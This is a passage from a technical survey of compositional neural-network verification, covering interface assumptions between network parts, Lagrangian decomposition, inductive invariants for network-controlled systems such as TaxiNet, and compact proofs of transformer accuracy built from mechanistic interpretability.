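| Queries proved, of 140 | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

Both CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT as the solver. The totals for NeuralSAT and for CoVeNN with and without refinement match those in the slides, and the published abstract reports a nearly sevenfold improvement. The other counts come from the submitted version.

Cutting alone added 31 proofs to NeuralSAT's 14, and refinement added another 50. Of those 50, nine were on the classifier with 18 blocks and the rest were on the autoencoders. On the base autoencoder, refinement tightened 91% of the neurons it could have tightened and narrowed their ranges by 31%. On the deepest classifier, it tightened about 1% and led to no further proofs. That classifier has over a million neurons, and all its layers except the last are convolutional. CoVeNN proved 13 of the 20 queries on it just by cutting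 it into three parts and passing rough ranges from one part to the next.

The total of 95 is CoVeNN's best result from several settings tested on the same queries. With 64 neurons selected per round instead of 128, CoVeNN proved 83. With 256, it proved 91 or 92, depending on F, because the extra proofs used up the time. At 128 neurons, changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by only one query. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tuning, but even the worst of these settings proved far more queries than either solver alone.

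The comparison is largely with solvers that ran out of memory, so a graphics card with more memory might narrow the gap. Running the failed queries on the main processor, with 128 GB of memory, did not help, because either the operating system stopped the solvers or a single pass of bound computation took over half an hour.

On classifiers with three, six and nine blocks, CoVeNN proved the same number of queries as NeuralSAT alone. This is only weak evidence that cutting loses little precision, because CoVeNN does not cut the six-block classifier. A better test would force CoVeNN to cut networks that NeuralSAT can also verify whole.

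CoVeNN also works with α,β-CROWN as its solver, but proved only 59 queries that way. The difference is mainly in the autoencoders, which contain transposed convolutions. Several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support these layers, and the solver was not tuned for them. On each classifier, the two versions were within one query of each other.

### What CoVeNN cannot settle

Forty-two of the 140 queries remained open under every solver and every version of CoVeNN. The version with NeuralSAT left 45 open. On the deep autoencoder, refinement ran until the time limit on 15 of the 20 queries.

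Some of the open properties may be false, but CoVeNN can only return a proof or "unknown". Suppose the solver finds a value z that satisfies the assumption but makes N₂ violate the property. This is a counterexample only if some permitted input x gives N₁(x) = z, and the assumption may well include values that N₁ never produces. A separate search could look for counterexamples by running the whole network on individual inputs, which takes much less memory than computing bounds for it. The submitted version proposes using failed proof attempts to decide which neurons to tighten, but CoVeNN doesn't do so yet. Software verifiers that learn assumptions as automata learn them from this kind of feedback.

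None of the 140 properties is known to be false, so the evaluation could hardly have exposed a false proof. The paper's soundness theorem holds only if the underlying solver is sound.

The assumptions themselves have a more basic weakness. They bound each neuron separately, so they lose relations between neurons, as in the |x| example. More refinement does not always help. Suppose N₁ takes x in [−1, 1] and passes on two copies of it, z₁ = x and z₂ = x, and N₂ computes

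y = ReLU(z₁) − z₂.

The output is 0 when x is positive and −x otherwise, so it never falls below 0. The range [−1, 1] is exact for both z₁ and z₂, so CoVeNN can't tighten it. But the two ranges leave out the fact that z₁ and z₂ are equal. They allow z₁ = −1 together with z₂ = 1, so the best lower bound that follows from them is y ≥ −1.

### Lagrangian decomposition

An older method can recover that fact without anyone stating it. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut the network at every layer and give each part its own copy of the values at the interface. Write ẑ_k for the values that enter the k-th activation layer. One copy, ẑ_(A,k), belongs to the part that produces these values, and the other, ẑ_(B,k), to the part that uses them. In the real network the copies are equal. The method drops this requirement and charges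 for any difference, at a price ρ_k for each value:

q(ρ) = min [ ẑ_(A,n) + Σ_k ρ_k · (ẑ_(B,k) − ẑ_(A,k)) ],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1 and ẑ_(A,n) is the network's output. Each part's copies must satisfy that part's own constraints, but they need not agree with the copies in the next part.

For any choice of multipliers ρ, q(ρ) is a lower bound on the output. When the network runs on a real input, the copies agree and every penalty term is zero. The minimum is therefore taken over a set that includes every real output, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. To prove that the output stays positive, a solver only has to find multipliers with q(ρ) > 0.

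Each copy appears in only one part of the formula, so the large minimisation splits into many small ones. Bunel and colleagues replace each undecided ReLU with a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains its graph over the neuron's range. A linear objective always reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner, so the program needs to check only three points for each undecided unit, and it can do this for all units at once on a graphics card.

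In the example with two copies of x, the formula becomes

q(ρ₁, ρ₂) = min[−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)x] + min[ReLU(z₁) + ρ₁z₁] + min[(ρ₂ − 1)z₂],

with x, z₁ and z₂ each free in [−1, 1]. If both prices are zero, the three minima are 0, 0 and −1, which is the poor bound from before. The program then moves each price in proportion to the difference between the copies. At zero prices, N₂'s minimum occurs at z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. Every x is equally good for N₁, so take x = 0. The differences are −1 and 1, and a step of size 1 makes the prices ρ₁ = −1 and ρ₂ = 1. All three minima are now 0, which proves y ≥ 0.

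With one cut, this amounts to assume-guarantee reasoning with a calculated assumption. Let c be the smallest value of −ρ · z over all outputs z of N₁, and let d be the smallest value of N₂(z) + ρ · z over the ranges at the interface. N₁ guarantees that ρ · z is at most −c, so the output of N₂ is at least c + d. In the example, the assumption is z₂ ≤ z₁. CoVeNN could not express this assumption because it allows only one neuron per inequality.

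Lagrangian decomposition still needs a range for every neuron, which it gets from a faster method. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, prove that for ReLU networks the best Lagrange multipliers give exactly the bound of a linear program that replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. The multipliers cannot express a condition such as "one of these two values is zero", so a solver must split the problem into cases to use such a condition.

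The main gain is speed. Bunel and colleagues report bounds comparable to those of standard linear-programming software in a fraction of the time, and a solver can stop the calculation at any point and still have a valid bound. De Palma and colleagues built the method into a branch-and-bound solver that cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete solvers. Their solver also uses a new rule for choosing which unit to split and runs many subproblems in parallel, so the decomposition accounts for only part of the speedup.

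### Keeping relations at the interface

Lagrangian decomposition can use richer sets in place of ranges. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes, which keep some of the relations between neurons. In the example, the zonotope for z₁ and z₂ is the diagonal line on which they are equal, and minimising y over that line gives 0 without any Lagrange multipliers.

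Richer sets make the small problems harder. When each neuron has its own range, the program can minimise over each one separately. Jordan and colleagues prove that with a zonotope, each small problem becomes as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. They compromise by grouping the neurons, often in pairs, and keeping only the relations within each group. The time to solve a pair grows only slightly faster than the number of vectors that define the zonotope. On classifiers of digits and small images, their bounds were tighter than those of the linear program with triangles and took less time to compute.

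CoVeNN could in principle also pass zonotopes between its parts. It would need a solver that accepts them as input sets, and would have to choose which relations among the thousands of neurons at a cut to keep.

### What solvers use now

De Palma and colleagues also show that symbolic bound propagation corresponds to one choice of dual variables, computable in a single backward pass through the network. Current solvers mostly start from such propagation and improve it directly. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each undecided ReLU, along with multipliers that represent the case splits made so far. De Palma has also moved towards this approach, and the solver in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) is a branch-and-bound framework that uses an implementation of α,β-CROWN. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds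 a step that uses linear constraints to trim the region under analysis, and reports up to 96% fewer subproblems in some cases.

These methods use symbolic bounds, so they keep relations that CoVeNN discards at a cut. In the example, they would substitute x for both z₁ and z₂ and immediately prove y ≥ 0. But they need the whole network in memory, which is why NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN failed on the deeper classifiers.

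Two papers from 2026 address related problems. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up bound computation by generating code for one fixed network and reusing it as a solver splits the input region. This might also suit CoVeNN, which sends the solver many queries about the same few subnetworks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) separates a network from the system it controls but does not divide the network itself.

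*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the standard query format, is more directly relevant to cuts between layers. It allows several networks in one query and lets an engineer place conditions on named values inside a network. The engineer can therefore write an assumption at a cut in a format meant for many solvers, but still has to find the assumption.

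## Separating a network from the system it controls or informs

When a network is one component of a larger system, the network's outputs are a natural place to divide the system, as in the earlier example of the braking car. But the network's output usually changes the state of the system, and the new state determines the network's next input. A proof about the system has to cover every repetition of this feedback loop.

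### Inductive invariants

An ordinary verification query covers one pass through the network. It can show that a controller never turns the wheel by more than ten degrees, but not where the car will be after a thousand such turns. The car's position also depends on how the rest of the system, known in this literature as the environment, responds to each output.

One approach computes the reachable states step by step, as Siefert and colleagues did for the pendulum, but errors accumulate and the result holds only for the number of steps computed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such guarantees usually cover only seconds, while a cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip, however long it is.

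An inductive invariant removes time from the problem. It is a condition Inv on the system's state such that:

- every initial state satisfies Inv;
- if a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that can follow it in one step;
- every state that satisfies Inv is safe.

A system that starts inside the invariant then never leaves it, so it stays safe for any number of steps. The second requirement, called inductiveness, is usually the hardest to check. It is stricter than requiring Inv to hold in every reachable state. For example, suppose a counter s starts at 0, adds 1 at each step, and goes back to 0 after 3. The condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive. The condition s ≠ 5 also holds in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive, because 4 satisfies it and the counter's rule leads from 4 to 5.

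### A bridge between network and environment

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from an invariant that a person proposes and check whether it is inductive. Let s be the current state, a = f(s) the network's action, and Env(s, a, s′) the condition that the environment can move from s to s′ under that action. The invariant is inductive if

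Inv(s) and a = f(s) and Env(s, a, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′).

General-purpose constraint solvers can read this formula, but f makes it too large for them. Solvers for networks cope with f but generally not with Env, which may mix the network's inputs and outputs in one equation or allow several next states. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the condition in two:

Inv(s) and a = f(s) ⟹ Bridge(s, a)
Bridge(s, a) and Env(s, a, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′)

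The first line leaves out the environment, and the second leaves out the network. Together they imply the original condition. The assumption that connects them is like CoVeNN's, except that it may refer to the network's input as well as its output.

The counter shows why the input matters. Suppose a network now controls it, and the environment resets s to 0 if a ≥ 0 and adds 1 if a < 0. The network correctly outputs −1 in states 0, 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. The strongest true statement about a alone is that it equals −1 or 1. This allows a = −1 in state 3, which would lead to 4, so the proof fails. The bridge

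(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1)

is enough. In a cut between layers, the second part of the network sees only the values at the interface. Here the environment has access to s anyway, so the bridge can keep the relation between input and output.

### Finding the bridge automatically

Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm builds the bridge out of pieces. It starts with a single piece p, the whole invariant, and proceeds as follows:

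1. Bound propagation computes a range ψ that contains every action the network can choose from a state in p.
2. A general-purpose solver, Z3, checks whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads back into the invariant. If so, the algorithm adds "p and ψ" to the bridge.
3. If not, Z3 checks whether all these combinations lead out of the invariant. If they do, the invariant is not inductive and the algorithm stops.
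4. Otherwise the algorithm cuts p into smaller pieces and tries each of them.

The first half of the split condition needs no separate check, because ψ is an over-approximation of what the network does on p.

For example, let a position x lie in [0, 1], let the network compute a = 1 − 2x, and let the next position be x + a/10. Over the whole interval, a lies in [−1, 1], and these bounds only place the next position in [−0.1, 1.1], which is too wide to prove that it stays in [0, 1]. Splitting the interval at ½ completes the proof. For x in [0, ½], a lies in [0, 1] and the next position in [0, 0.6]. For x in [½, 1], a lies in [−1, 0] and the next position in [0.4, 1]. The bridge therefore has two pieces, one for each half of the interval.

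This is the input splitting that branch and bound uses, but here the pieces also record which actions go with which states.

### From an hour to seconds

The case studies use a point moving in a square. A network with two hidden layers takes the coordinates x and y as input and outputs a movement (a, b). The next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). In a second version, the environment multiplies the movement by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. The point must stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98, and the proposed invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks of different sizes for each version and compared their algorithm with running Z3 on the unsplit condition, with a one-hour limit.

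| Neurons per layer | Exact movement, unsplit | Exact movement, split | Varying movement, unsplit | Varying movement, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 h | 0.5 s |
| 64 | over 1 h | 0.8 s | over 1 h | 0.6 s |
| 128 | over 1 h | 2.2 s | over 1 h | 1.4 s |
| 1,024 | over 1 h | 1.9 s | over 1 h | 5.2 s |

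The algorithm settled all 18 cases, each in under six seconds. It proved 17 invariants inductive and refuted the other, which was for the network with 128 neurons per layer and exact movement. That system may still be safe, because the point may never reach the states from which it would leave the rectangle.

The comparison is biased towards the split method, because Z3 is not designed for networks and the bound propagation ran on a graphics card. But without the split, a specialised tool could not be used at all. Zhou and Tripakis also tried to pass the whole condition to network verifiers, which could not express the arithmetic that joins x to a.

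The maze is also a small problem. NNV, the reachability tool from the pendulum benchmark, took a few seconds to compute 50 steps with the largest network, although it and a similar tool failed on some other cases because their over-approximations grew too large. The algorithm halves a piece along every dimension, so with two state variables one cut produces four pieces, and with six it produces 64. The hardest proof in the table needed 102 cuts, which makes a bridge of 307 rectangles. The algorithm may also keep cutting forever, though it never did in these tests. A person still has to find the invariant, and Zhou and Tripakis name automating this step as future work.

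### An aircraft that steers by camera

Zhou and Tripakis's method needs a network whose outputs a solver can bound and a set of inputs that a formula can describe. Systems that steer by camera often meet neither condition. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture of a taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, which a controller uses to steer. Nobody has a formula for all the pictures that a camera could take from one position, in every light and weather.

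In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) remove the camera and the network and work out which sequences of estimates the remaining system can tolerate. They want to guarantee that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line and that its heading stays within 35 degrees of it.

The result is the weakest assumption. A camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole system is safe with them, so any stricter assumption would rule out some safe perception. In a chain f₂ ∘ f₁, the counterpart is the set of all intermediate values that f₂ maps to an acceptable output. CoVeNN starts with f₁ instead.

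Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote a finite model of the rest of the system by hand. Its coarsest version divides the distance into three bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres to either side of the centre line, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The three commands are go straight, turn left and turn right. The model is safe if the estimates are always correct.

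A program computes the assumption directly from this model. It doesn't learn it: the procedure uses no membership or equivalence queries, and no data from the network. It has four steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one automaton, add an error state for violations, and hide every signal except the true positions and the estimates.
2. Carry errors backwards. If the model can go from some state to the error without a new estimate in between, no network could prevent this, so that state counts as an error too.
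3. Merge states that the visible signals cannot tell apart. If one of the merged states is an error, so is the whole group.
4. Allow any sequence that never occurs in the model, and delete the error state.

Păsăreanu had earlier helped develop a way to learn such assumptions with the L* algorithm, and the paper mentions learning as an option if constructing them directly becomes too slow.

### The seven-state assumption

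For use during operation, the assumption can refer only to estimates, since the system has no other access to its true position. With three bands, the model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. The program's output can be written as a table in which each row is one state of the assumption:

| Aircraft's true state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
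| Centre, heading straight | no change | left band, heading left | right band, heading right |
| Left band, heading left | unsafe | unsafe | left band, heading straight |
| Left band, heading straight | no change | unsafe | centre, heading right |
| Centre, heading right | right band, heading right | centre, heading straight | unsafe |
| Right band, heading right | unsafe | right band, heading straight | unsafe |
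| Right band, heading straight | no change | centre, heading left | unsafe |
| Centre, heading left | left band, heading left | unsafe | centre, heading straight |

The columns are commands because the nine estimates matter only through the command they trigger. If the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, the only safe command is a left turn. Three different estimates produce it, so two wrong answers do no harm. (The controller code printed in the paper has a misprint in the rule for going straight. The table follows the text and the printed automaton.)

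The assumption grows slowly as the bands get finer. For 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The reported assumption sizes all fit the formula of 3n + 1 states for n + 1 bands, which is three headings per band minus two combinations that cannot occur at the edges.

The rule also shows a limit of the example. The model always starts at the centre, heading straight, and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands so far determine the aircraft's true state, and the automaton tracks it. Inside this model, a program could steer safely without a camera. A real aircraft does not move in whole bands, so the automaton's record would drift from the true position, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

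### Stopping the aircraft when the assumption fails

The run-time monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, follows the automaton and aborts as soon as an estimate would trigger an unsafe command. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in systems with random steps, to confirm that the monitored model never violates either property.

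The monitor keeps the model safe by aborting the run, and it would do so often. In a PRISM analysis using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks tested. The model doesn't cover whether the aircraft can abort safely, so someone has to ensure that separately.

Without a monitor, assume-guarantee reasoning also requires a proof that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption on real images. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this proof infeasible and do not attempt it. For one of their networks, the measured errors suggest that the assumption is sometimes violated. Suppose again that the aircraft is in the right band and heading right. The error rates in the paper's PRISM model, which treats errors in distance and heading as independent, imply that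 the network's estimate triggers something other than a left turn about 26% of the time.

The assumption is still useful as a requirement. A version that includes true positions gives a rule for each position that lists the acceptable estimates. If the camera and network satisfied every rule, the model would be safe. Engineers can test the rules on single labelled images, and the network can satisfy them without always giving the correct answer. The project's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

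### Error rates in place of a proof

The error rates in the monitor experiment come from a separate study of the same system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with random choices, whose probabilities are based on how often the network gives each answer for each true state on a set of labelled images. Of 7,035 images taken with the aircraft heading straight, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right. In the model, an aircraft heading straight is therefore classified as heading straight with probability 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

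The size of this description depends on the number of possible answers, not the size of the network. The result is a probability rather than a guarantee, and it relies on the test images being independent samples of what the camera will see in operation. Because the counts come from a finite sample, Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the final probability.

They also consider a guard, a set of rules extracted from the network that identify images on which it is likely to be accurate. About 82% of the test images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of failures. In the model, each new image passes or fails independently of earlier ones. On a real taxiway, a skid mark or a low sun could spoil many images in a row, and the model's estimates would then be too optimistic, both for the guard and for the network's errors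 in general.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, address one cause of such runs of errors, the lighting. TaxiNet's estimate of the heading was right for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They build a separate model for each condition and analyse periods of 20 steps. For each starting state, a summary of the period gives the probability b of an error and the probabilities A of ending in each of the other states. Two periods in sequence then have the summary

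A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂,

so the tool analyses each kind of period once and combines the results by matrix multiplication. The summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds in total. Computing the error probabilities for 64 bright periods with PRISM alone took 482 seconds.

Lighting matters a great deal. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case probability of an error over two periods is 3% in bright light, 32% if only the second period is dark, and 55% if both periods are dark. A single model built from all the images gives 31%, which is far too high for bright light and too low for two dark periods.

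### An invariant for probabilities

For lighting that nobody can predict, Watson and colleagues bring back the inductive invariant, this time as a condition φ on the probabilities of being in each state. They look for a φ and a number ε such that, in every kind of period, a start that satisfies φ leads to an error with probability at most ε, and the probabilities satisfy φ again if no error occurs. Over k periods in any order, the probability of an error is then at most

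1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They illustrate this with a system that has two ordinary states. In each period it fails with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, and it changes from one to the other with probability 0.2. Let φ require that neither state has probability above 0.7. The worst start has probability 0.7 on the first state and 0.3 on the second, which gives ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the system survives, the new probabilities are about 0.58 and 0.42, so φ still holds. (The paper claims ε = 0.15 for this example, which is too low.)

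For TaxiNet in bright light, suitable starting conditions allow ε = 0.01, so the bound after ten periods is about 10%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the reported ε is 0.306, which gives bounds of 52% after two periods and 97% after ten. These bounds are sound but of little use. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the high probabilities literally, since they come from coarse models of the real systems.

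### Dividing the driving task

The scenarios in that paper follow an earlier idea. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues divide a driving task before training any networks. Their simulated racing car measures the distance to the walls with 1,081 laser beams. They describe a track as a sequence of segments of five kinds, which they call modes: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. They train a separate, relatively small network for each mode.

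Each mode has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, speeds and angles. A verifier has to prove that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without crashing. Each exit region must also lead into the entry region of whatever segment comes next. The car can then complete a track of any length built from the five segments. The regions serve as an inductive invariant that the car has to satisfy only once per segment, and each proof covers only the limited time between those points.

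The car has no direct information about which segment it is in, so another network predicts the mode from the laser measurements. This network will sometimes be wrong, because a sharp turn looks like a straight track until the corner comes within range. The proofs therefore cover the car with all its networks, including moments when the wrong controller is active.

People chose the modes, but a program proposes the regions. It simulates the car, finds boxes consistent with the runs so far, and passes them to the verifier. Ivanov and colleagues also report that one network for a whole track was much harder to train. Their method requires training the networks to fit the division, so it does not offer a way to divide an existing network.

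### Taking the contract from control theory

For some systems, control theory already provides the assumption. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state without choosing among them. Someone first proves in differential dynamic logic that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. This logic handles programs combined with differential equations, so the proof covers continuous motion as well as separate time steps. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a query that checks whether the network's action is allowed in every state that satisfies the proof's invariant. If a sound solver verifies this, the safety proof also applies to the network.

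Their running example is a cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified version. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which it closes, B the strongest braking, and T the longest time between decisions. The driver can still avoid a crash if the gap exceeds v²/(2B), so this is a natural invariant. The car may choose an acceleration a for the next T seconds if the gap will still be long enough afterwards:

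p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

With a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and one second between decisions, any acceleration up to about 1.8 metres per second squared is allowed. The network can choose any value within that limit, for example to save fuel.

Like Zhou and Tripakis's bridge, the condition relates the network's input to its output, but it comes from the environment's side. It contains squared terms, and standard network solvers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and passes the resulting queries to an existing solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the exact condition in a region where the network is affine. For ReLU networks, the combination is sound and complete.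 On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all regions containing counterexamples in unsafe ones.

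## Using the parts that training leaves inside a network

The divisions described so far follow a formula's order of operations, a network's layers, or the line between a network and its surroundings. Training may also leave parts with separate jobs inside a network, even though no engineer designed them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such parts by working back from a network's weights to the algorithm they carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to shorten proofs of a model's performance.

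Their proofs establish a lower bound on accuracy, for example that a network answers correctly on at least 95% of all possible inputs. Unlike a verification query, such a bound allows some errors, but it covers the network's whole input space. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A bound of at least 0% takes no computation, but it is vacuous. A compact proof takes far fewer operations than running every input and still gives a useful bound.

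### How a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and no ReLU units. The head gives each of the four numbers a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If we leave out some small effects of position, the network's score for an answer z is

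α₁C(t₁, z) + α₂C(t₂, z) + α₃C(t₃, z) + α₄C(t₄, z) + D(t₄, z),

where t₁ to t₄ are the inputs and each weight α_i is proportional to e^(S(t₄, t_i)). S, C and D are tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, which a program can calculate from the weights. S contains the attention scores. C contains what each number adds to each answer when the head attends to it, and D contains what the last number adds directly, bypassing the head.

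Each table has a simple role. S rises steadily with t_i and hardly depends on t₄, so larger numbers get more weight. On average, an increase of 1 multiplies the weight by 3.4. At that rate, the 10 in the sequence 5, 10, 7, 9 gets a weight of 76% and the 9 gets 22%. If the other three numbers are all 9, the 10 gets 53%. C mostly copies numbers. For those above about 7, the largest entry in a row is the one for the number itself. The entries of D are small.

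Gross and colleagues worked this out from one network and then confirmed that it describes all 151, whose average accuracy is 99.92%.

### Fewer cases, looser bounds

There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The split into three tables makes it unnecessary to check them all. Take the sequence 40, 12, 25, 7 and compare the right answer, 40, with some wrong answer w. The network prefers 40 if the sum of the following terms over the four inputs is positive:

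e^(S(7, t_i)) × [C(t_i, 40) − C(t_i, w) + D(7, 40) − D(7, w)].

Let p be the term for 12, q the term for 25, and F the sum of the terms for 40 and 7. If the network is right on 40, 12, 12, 7 and on 40, 25, 25, 7, then F + 2p and F + 2q are both positive. Their average, F + p + q, is positive too, so the network is also right on 40, 12, 25, 7.

A program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for position by assuming the worst order. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence.

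The same approach works on longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof gives an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes, while running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. Gross and colleagues tested 604 further networks, with sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

Still shorter proofs replace the loop over the third number with a worst-case assumption. For a chosen gap g, the proof assumes that every number at least g below the largest makes the worst contribution that any of them could. A sequence counts as an error if it contains another number less than g below the largest, even if the network gets it right. Using a gap of 2 in every case would exclude 6% of all sequences this way, and a gap of 5 would exclude 23%.

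These proofs also bound each table separately, which loses the relations between tables, just as separate ranges do at a cut between layers. If one part contributes y and another −y, with y between 0 and 63, the separate minimums add up to −63 instead of 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. This gives the exact answer in the example and raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% in the networks.

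| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Operations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, without moving averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, simplified S | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Subcubic, simplified S and D | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, S and D never multiplied out | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The 102 strategies are running every sequence, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the subcubic proof. All are sound for any weights, so a wrong idea of how the network works can only loosen the bound. The strategies in the later rows of the table use more knowledge of the network but save almost no computation at this size. They make S and D faster to check, but the program still has to calculate C in full, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying with less computation.

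### How unexplained errors grow

The last row is so low because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. S is a product of four matrices, and in the network they studied most closely, one simple pattern, that larger numbers score higher, is almost 500 times as strong as the next. A program can treat the strongest patterns exactly and needs only an upper limit on the effect of the rest.

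That effect is small. The remainder changes the difference in score between two numbers by less than 1.85, while an increase of 1 in the number itself changes the score by about 7. (Both figures are before the network divides the scores by a constant.) But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which is the work that the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. The cheaper bounds are much looser:

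- If the program multiplies the matrices and then bounds the most that the product can stretch any vector, the limit is 10.7.
- If it bounds the stretch of each matrix separately and multiplies the four bounds, the limit is 43.
- If it uses only the sum of the squared entries in each matrix, the limit is 2,732, six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

The second and third bounds allow for the case where each matrix's worst output is exactly the next one's worst input. This doesn't happen in the real network, but the program has no short argument to rule it out. A more specialised bound gives 5.7 if the program multiplies some of the matrices and 97 if it multiplies none. On this network, with D simplified in both cases, multiplying none of the matrices instead of some lowers the accuracy bound from 64% to 29%.

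Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. One option they suggest is to estimate typical errors instead of bounding the worst case, but the result would no longer be sound.

### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to ReLU networks. Each network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from combining them. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

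The explanation is symmetry, which is easier to see in the simpler case of adding hours on a clock. Suppose a network's score for the answer z to x + y depends only on z − x − y, counted around the clock. Changing x or y then only shifts the list of scores, so if the right answer scores highest for one pair of inputs, it does so by the same margin for all 144 pairs. Wu and colleagues found a similar structure in many of their networks. The hidden units form groups, and each group has one unit for every pair of vectors from a small set, so a set of five vectors gives 25 units. Changing the inputs rearranges the vectors, which only changes the order of the terms in a sum.

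Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that has this symmetry exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead with a single run, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones for each pair. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that pair.

On 100 networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The bound was 0% for about half, and inspection showed that many of those networks lacked part of the structure, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no unit. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave a bound of 0% for all 100. Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since translating the explanation into a proof may have loosened the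 bound unnecessarily.

Saving about 1.5 seconds has no practical value, but the method exposed gaps in explanations that had looked complete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations obtained by other means. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses a similar gap in networks that perform modular addition, where earlier work had left the ReLU layer unexplained or only listed its response to every input.

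### Letting a program find the parts

In all these cases a person had to find the parts and write the proof strategy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate both. A crosscoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the values in many layers of the original network from one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time. The features serve as the parts, and one general procedure turns any crosscoder into a proof.

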